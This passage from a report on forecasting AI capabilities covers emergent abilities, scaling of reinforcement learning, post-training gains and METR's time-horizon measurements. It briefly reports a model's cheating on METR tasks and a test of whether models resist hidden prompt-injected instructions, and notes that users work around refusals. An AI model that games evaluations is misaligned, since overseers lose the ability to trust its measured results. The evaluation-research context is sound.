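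Testing with PassUntil also revealed tasks that didn't fit the formula. Under the formula, each equal step up in model size multiplies −ln(pass rate) by the same factor. In an invented example, this quantity falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5, so the pass rate rises from 0.005 to 0.7 to 8 percent. If the third value were 1.5 instead, the pass rate would be 22 percent, but a forecaster who had fitted the formula to the first two points would have predicted 8 percent.

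Hu and colleagues found this kind of acceleration on five of eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd rule from examples. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts, so the curves had gaps. They suggested that a model contains two mechanisms for the task and that the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. Needing several steps to reach an answer can't explain the acceleration, because if each step followed the formula, the hardest one would increasingly hold the model back and the curve would bend the other way. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted better, though it had more constants to adjust, and they called their own check superficial. If they are right, a curve that fits small models perfectly can still mispredict larger ones, because the mechanism that will matter later barely affects the small models' results.

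Multiple-choice tests need a different approach, because lucky guesses hide very small success rates. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, including MMLU and the GSM8K maths word problems, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

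When Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy, the threshold remained on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, which is evidence of a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. A forecaster can still miss that bend. The threshold's value, a training loss of 2.2, applies only to the text and tokenizer used in that study.

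### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Most charts of emergent abilities show a single training run at each size. Another run with the same data and settings could have come out differently if it had used a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other random choices. To measure this variation, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

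At many sizes, some networks handled the longer sums well, others failed, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 0, and the share of successful runs at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. The average score then rises smoothly, from 9 to 27 to 54 to 81 percent. But a researcher who trains only one network of each size may well see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and report that the ability appeared suddenly.

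The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token. This counts against the claim that better measurement always removes a jump. There was also a true minimum size, since single-layer networks failed however wide they were. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did, so testing only one run per size can make an ability seem to require a much larger network than it does.

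Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with models from Qwen2.5, a downloadable family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They randomly reset parts of the final layers 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero, worse than guessing, because they failed to give any of the listed options. At 10 percent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or above. A model three times as large had no group near zero on the 10 percent mixture.

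Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions can account for part of a jump on MMLU, but not all of it. In Du's experiments, scores on a reading test with a very similar format improved from the start, while GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, had the same threshold as MMLU.

Whether a training run produces an ability can depend on chance, and a developer usually trains only one frontier model. A forecast would therefore need the odds that the run succeeds as well as the score it would get if it did. Chance probably matters more when the ability is close to the limit of what the model can learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how Pythia, a family of small research models, learned to continue a repeated sequence, using ten runs at each of five sizes. At the smaller sizes some runs never learned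 the task, but at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten did. The step at which they learned it varied randomly but was earlier, on average, in larger models. By the end of training, the larger models no longer differed on this task.

### Easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while performance on different questions changes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped the 14,042 questions in MMLU by how well smaller models did on them and plotted the results of 56 models for each group. On the easiest questions, models first improved with compute, then got worse, then improved again. On the hardest, they got worse before getting better. The two trends cancelled out over a wide range of compute, and the overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where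 both groups started improving.

One of the hardest questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and the correct option is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave that option an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for from hot to cold, which would have been right without the "doesn't". Models that have learned some physics but miss the negation do worse on this question than models that have learned nothing.

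The sorting may account for some of the pattern, though. Suppose mid-sized models only become more confident, and which questions they get right is mostly luck. Sorting by the results would put the lucky questions in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group, so the two groups' scores would diverge even if no model had learned anything.

Wu and Lo turned their finding into a forecasting method. Using only models from before the take-off, they fitted one curve to results on the easy questions and another to results on the hard ones, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. They tested the method on three benchmarks. On MMLU it predicted the coming rise, which an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed. However, they chose the threshold by eye when they could already see the later results, and they chose types of curve to suit the shapes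 they had already seen. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a rise is coming would find it harder to choose the curves.

### Circuits that form during training

Some researchers have examined the inside of networks to see what changes when an ability appears. They look for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out one operation. In a transformer, these circuits rely heavily on attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one.

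An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again, the head finds the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form during a short period of training, and that models become much better at using earlier text in the same period. The researchers checked that this period didn't coincide with a planned change in the training settings, and they saw the same pattern in small models trained on different text. During this period, models got worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as one would expect if they had begun to copy.

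Baherwani and colleagues tested more directly whether the model lacked only the right attention patterns. They took a copy of Pythia saved just before an ability appeared and forced up to 16 of its attention heads to use the patterns from the next saved copy, leaving all other parameters unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. The tasks were simple and the models tiny by current standards, but experiments this clear on what causes an ability to appear are rare.

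The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but begins to solve new ones only much later. A standard example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorises the sums it has seen, but its accuracy on other sums stays low for a long time before rising sharply.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds numbers. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, and adds two numbers by making one rotation after the other. Once they knew this, they could measure how much of the mechanism was in place at each point in training. The mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed flat. Accuracy rose sharply only near the end, as the network lost the memorised answers.

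Forecasters would like a measure such as this, which changes before the score does. But researchers typically develop such measures by studying the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Nanda and his colleagues, for example, needed a network that could already add. The same review describes a more encouraging result. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory implied that a network that had already grokked could go back to memorising if it was trained further on too little data, and their experiment confirmed this. The theory had correctly predicted new behaviour, though again in toy networks whose circuits researchers could identify.

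### When larger models do worse

Sometimes the small models' scores show a clear trend in the wrong direction. In 2022, researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that it drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second prize.

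People find most of the winning tasks very easy. In one, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. Larger models have learned more strongly what usually comes next in a text, and in both tasks that is the wrong answer. Some other winning tasks contain an easier task that a model could mistake for the real one, such as answering a question as if an added "not" weren't there. Others give correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

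Training the contest's largest models took about 5.6 × 10^23 operations. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the eleven tasks with PaLM, whose training took nearly five times as many. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six others they fell at first and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. When the researchers added a single worked example to the prompt, scores on the remaining four also turned upward or levelled off.

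They suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, that medium-sized models do the distracting task instead, and that large models ignore the distraction and do the real task. This resembles the pattern on Wu and Lo's hard questions, but it is only a hypothesis. Even when performance recovered with size, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest on several tasks. Performance can also rise with size and then fall. One winning task tests whether a model keeps following an instruction to ignore any later instructions in its input. Some models got better at this with size and then got worse, which matters to anyone who wants to stop hidden text in a web page from taking control of an AI agent.

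### Forecasting an ability before any model shows it

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, set themselves the hardest version of the problem. Every available model is still guessing, and the forecaster has to say at what loss the guessing will stop. They noticed that if they gave a model some extra training on a task, known as fine-tuning, the threshold moved to weaker models. The more examples they used, the further it moved. So they fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, found the threshold for each number and fitted a curve:

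threshold loss = k × (ln D)^α + C

D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then extrapolated the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to forecast the loss at which a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, using copies of the one with 3 billion parameters to predict when those with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. By leaving out the stronger copies, they measured how early a forecast could still work:

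| Test | Compute at the threshold, relative to the largest model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming ability from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, but only on problems that its small models could already solve occasionally. Snell and colleagues say their method may not predict far enough ahead when the stakes are high.

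They also judged success fairly generously, counting any forecast that came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs more than five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. So a forecast could count as a success and still misplace the threshold by more than the lead it claimed. Many forecasts were much closer than that, but the leads in the table are best read as rough.

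Their most ambitious forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. All three of Meta's Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2 percent of them. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold, and they predicted from the curve that Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

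Nobody knows whether fine-tuning speeds up the growth of an ability or uncovers one that was already there. Either way, the threshold at which a dangerous skill appears with fine-tuning may matter more than the threshold without it. If a model's parameters are public, anyone with suitable examples can fine-tune it, so the skill is available as soon as fine-tuning can produce it.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues used in 2024 to predict how well a new model would use tools, such as other programs, when small models couldn't do it at all. They compared the scores of several existing models to find other tasks on which the models differed in much the same way as they did on tool use. They dropped tasks on which small models gave unstable results, tested early versions of the new model on the rest, and combined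 the scores into a forecast. In their case study, the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual results.

The method works only if the link between the proxy tasks and tool use still holds for the new model. A model trained on a lot of code might do well on proxies that involve programming and still be poor at choosing the right tool. The method also requires test results from models that can already use tools. A developer with less capable models can use results from a competitor's models, but the leading developer has no such results to use.

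Each of these methods requires something that a forecaster may not have:

| Method | What the forecaster needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts (PassUntil) | A reliable way to check answers, and small models that succeed at least once in about 100,000 tries |
| Separate curves for easy and hard questions | A finished test, and a good guess at the shape of each curve |
| Measuring a circuit as it forms | A network that already has the ability, and an explanation of how it works |
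| Fine-tuning | Training examples of the ability, and a model within about two to four times the necessary compute |
| Proxy tasks | Test results from models that already have the ability, and related tasks that weaker models can do |

All of them also require someone to have named the ability first. Tasks that every current model fails are an obvious place to look for candidates. In 2022, BIG-Bench still had dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

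Naming the right ability may not be enough to predict it, either. Someone forecasting in early 2021 how well models would solve maths word problems would have picked an important skill with good tests, but they would probably have had the models give their answers directly. Even if they had thought to ask for the steps first, they would have found no benefit in small models.

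## Gains from post-training that the loss does not show

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has almost the same loss as GPT-4o from May 2024, but it is much better at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI produced the difference through post-training. A forecaster who knew only the losses would have expected the models to be equally capable. Such gains are harder to forecast than the loss, partly because someone has to invent the methods first.

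### Equal loss, unequal ability

When Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in December 2026, he compared them with scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
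| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The scores, like the losses, are best compared between models from the same company, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss only 0.002 lower. If scores rise with falling loss at the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to gain those 22 points from pretraining alone. At the pace it was lowering loss before 2026, that would have taken almost three years. Two models are weak evidence for that rate, but o3's gain is so much larger than its loss would predict that even a large error in the rate wouldn't explain the difference.

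The biggest jumps came when the companies introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's first, o1, scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points the Sonnet models gained. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5.

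In 2026 the score kept rising while the loss barely changed, though the gains were smaller than before. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6, while the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's own summary that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A developer with a good base model can apply every known post-training method, so a low loss makes some minimum level of ability likely. But the loss does not show what the next method will add.

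### How a model improves on the same base

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters after the developer has measured the base model's loss. In a common version, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program marks each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the average mark from each mark. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all count as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A better base model helps partly because it solves more of the hard problems at least occasionally, so it can learn from them.

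A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so it can do more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. If it writes 5,000 tokens first, it does thousands of times as much arithmetic as it would if it answered immediately. It can also use its intermediate results, check them and start again if they look wrong, and reinforcement learning teaches it to do this well.

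Extra attempts also help. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. But someone still has to pick out the right answer. Automatic tests can often do this for a computer program, but usually not for a business plan.

Tools can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. The model can use a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for facts it never learned. It can also run a program it has written, read the error message and fix the mistake. Like the worked examples that nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, tools can raise a score without changing the model's parameters.

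### Ivanov's estimate for open models

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures cover only a few models, and outsiders can't measure those models' losses. Ivanov could measure the losses of his 19 models because their weights are public. He included every reasoning model that had both an index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

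He fitted a linear formula:

index score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The constant c is the number of points by which a model should beat one released a year earlier with the same loss. He estimated c at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. So about half of that progress would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

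Small changes to the method hardly affected the result. Larger changes, such as using only one company's models, sometimes changed the estimate more, but 52 percent always stayed within the margin of error.

The formula doesn't measure post-training directly, however. It uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months without lowering the loss. Better reinforcement learning is probably a large part of that, but developers may also have chosen pretraining text that helps more with benchmark questions than with text in general, or let more test questions leak into the training data. A straight line also assumes that a year adds the same number of points to a weak model as to a strong one.

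All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with the switch to reasoning. That may be why the gap between GPT-4o and o3, released less than a year apart, is about three times what the formula predicts from their dates. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which involved no such switch, gained 2.9 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four months, or about 9 a year, which is closer to Ivanov's estimate.

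Ivanov doubts whether his result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, especially if the companies agreed to stop lowering the loss. They would then put more effort into post-training. That could speed up the gains from it, or the companies might run out of easy improvements.

### Extrapolating a reinforcement learning run

A developer about to spend heavily on reinforcement learning would like a curve like the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

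pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far for reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling is the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.

The curve separates how fast a training method works from the highest pass rate it can approach. In an invented example, two methods start from a pass rate of 20 percent, with B equal to 1. The faster method covers half the distance from 20 percent to its ceiling of 50 percent in 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slower one needs 6,000 GPU-hours to get halfway to its ceiling of 60 percent.

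| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 43% | 40% |
| 18,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 54,000 | 49% | 56% |

A developer who compared the two after 6,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. A model allowed to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 learned more slowly at first but ended up better. Training on more problems at each step had a similar effect. Ceilings also depended on small technical details. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

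Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly tested the model on them, with 16 attempts at each. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both times, the later results stayed close to the predicted curve. When they ran the same recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

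These forecasts are accurate, but they cover only a twofold or nearly threefold increase in compute, compared with a factor of ten thousand for GPT-4's loss. OpenAI also predicted that loss without using any results from the large run, whereas Khatri and colleagues had to complete the first third or half of a run to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Nobody has shown publicly that the curve gives accurate forecasts over an increase that large.

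The method also works only for training runs that stay stable. Some of the recipes tested became unstable in longer runs, and a smooth curve through the early results does not predict this.

Even a correct forecast covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The large runs also improved steadily on AIME, a separate mathematics competition. But when the researchers trained on fewer problems at each step, scores on other tests stopped rising early. A developer who watched only the predicted pass rate on the 1,000 reserved problems would have missed this, because that rate kept improving.

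### A straight line or a ceiling?

In 2026 several research groups replaced the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two and points out that gains usually level off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so they may see only the part of the curve that looks straight.

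Both curves fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Both also gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and average scores up to about twice the compute, but the forecasts for programming and planning were less accurate because training was noisier in those areas.

The choice between a straight line and an S-shaped curve matters much more when extrapolating further. In the invented example, the slow method rises from 40 to 50 percent between 6,000 and 18,000 GPU-hours. A straight line through those two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, predicts 60 percent at 54,000 GPU-hours and 70 percent at 162,000. The S-shaped curve predicts 56 and 59 percent. The floor in the pretraining formula causes the same difficulty.

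A better base model can raise the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its estimated ceiling was much higher. This fits Pachocki's view that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. But it doesn't show how high the ceiling is for today's best base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into AI researchers better than any human. They don't know to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better pretraining, and no published curve settles that question.

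None of these curves can predict when a company will adopt a new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the index nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both, and that Anthropic got it working later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to help from coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, two leading companies got the same method working more than a year apart, and their losses did not show the delay.

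### Measuring the gains as compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) predates reasoning models. It reviews published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. It tries to compare them on one scale by estimating each improvement's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to raise the score by the same amount.

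Suppose a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 40 percent on a test, and one trained with ten times as many scores 50 percent. Giving the smaller model a search engine raises its score to 47 percent. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the search engine raises the score as much as multiplying the training compute by 10^0.7, or about five.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed improvements made after training and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Where an improvement needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost.

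*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same idea to describe the pace of progress. It estimates that more computing power and better pretraining methods are together equivalent to increasing compute more than tenfold each year, and that post-training raises this to more than thirtyfold. On that estimate, post-training multiplies the yearly gain by about three.

A single number for all tasks doesn't show how much a gain varies between them. A search engine, for example, may help a lot with trivia questions and not at all with algebra. Multiplying the gains from two improvements can also overstate their combined effect, because both may correct the same mistakes. If a model can already check its arithmetic with a calculator, checking it again by careful reasoning adds little. Converting a gain into an equivalent amount of training compute is also misleading on tests where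 more compute barely raises the score, because even a small improvement then converts to an enormous amount of compute.

The larger problem for a forecaster is that researchers can calculate a compute-equivalent gain only after someone has invented and tested the method. The 2023 estimates showed that improvements that took little compute could be large, which was a good reason to expect more of them. But no one could have used those estimates to predict that a model with GPT-4o's loss would gain 15.5 points by learning to reason at length.

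### Why a test at release gives only a lower bound

Testers measure the best result they can get with the prompts, tools and training methods they try. Other people will later try methods that the testers didn't think of or that didn't exist yet. The old methods will still work, so the best result anyone can get from the model can only stay the same or rise. A sound test at release therefore gives a lower bound on what people can later make the model do. A score inflated by leaked questions or a lucky run isn't a reliable lower bound, because the model may never have had the ability it seemed to show.

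The later gains can be large. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, as their losses suggest, then a tester who examined GPT-4o in May 2024 saw a score 22 points below what the same base model would support within a year. The best models across all companies have improved by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's version of the index. If the two versions use points of similar size, the gain equals about 16 months of progress at that rate.

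How quickly people find such gains depends on who has access to the model. Only OpenAI could train GPT-4o's base model into a reasoning model, although users could improve their prompts and connect their own tools. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can train it further, and the developer can't take it back if someone then discovers a dangerous ability.

Outside testers are often at a disadvantage because they may have only days to test a model, while later users have months to find ways around its refusals. Testers who can't switch off the refusals have to count each one as a failure, even when the model could have answered. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it's dangerous.

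One way to allow for these gains is to make two forecasts, as Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* does for tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The low forecast assumes a simple agent that nobody has optimised and that uses no extra computation while it works. The high forecast assumes better tools, prompts and surrounding software. The difference between them is an estimate of how much a basic test would miss. But the high forecast relies on methods that people had already found, so a new method could take a model above it too.

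## Extrapolating trends in measured ability

Individual training methods are hard to predict, but developers have found new ones fairly often, and their combined effect may be regular even if their individual effects are not. A forecaster can therefore ignore the causes of progress, plot the best results so far against their dates and extend the line. Engineers used Moore's law to forecast the power of computer chips this way for decades.

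Forecasters need a measure that can track models' abilities over many years. A single benchmark rarely can, because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale that covers a wider range of ability.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as fast as they could, typically writing a function or training a small classifier. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

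METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the success rate is one half when t equals h. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is therefore one hour.

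The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method doesn't produce the exponential growth.

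### How much the slope matters

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in the horizon. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every three and a half months. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025 and counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours.

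| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 | Horizon reaches a work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours | late 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours | September 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 54 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | February 2027 |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week falls between the second and third rows of the table. The seven-month trend line was based on the longest record, but its forecast was under 20 hours. The comparison is rough, since METR also changed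 its tasks in November.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra had to choose between these slopes to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and her 80th percentile at about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

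Forecasters find it hard to decide how much of the past to include. A long record gives a steadier estimate of the slope, but it covers years in which developers trained models differently. With a short record, a forecaster can mistake two or three strong releases for a new trend.

### How uncertain the horizons are

The estimate for any one model is very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

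One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In the version of the task set that METR used for most of 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder, only five tasks were 16 hours or longer, so when Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, METR could hardly measure how far past 16 hours the horizon extended.

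The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available online had a larger effect, lowering the horizon to about 7 hours.

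METR considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. The selection can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. The estimated horizon fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5, steepening the trend between them.

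Testers sometimes disagree about what counts as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if as success.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the line through them would have the same slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, adjusting for failed human attempts and poorly measured times. Some adjustments changed the horizons by a factor of more than two, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

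An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Forecasts far beyond the longest tasks depend mainly on the shape of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the data, and all four fitted equally well. The horizon passes 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 with a straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 with a line that bends upwards. It is also unclear what a 125-year horizon would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take even a few months involve people working together.

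The horizons apply only to the kind of work METR tested, mostly software. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive, so Epoch AI uses benchmark results that already exist. The difficulty is that researchers tested old models on easy benchmarks and new models on hard ones, and a score of 60 percent means something different on each. Epoch borrows a solution from educational testing called item response theory:

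expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program looks for the values of all three that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

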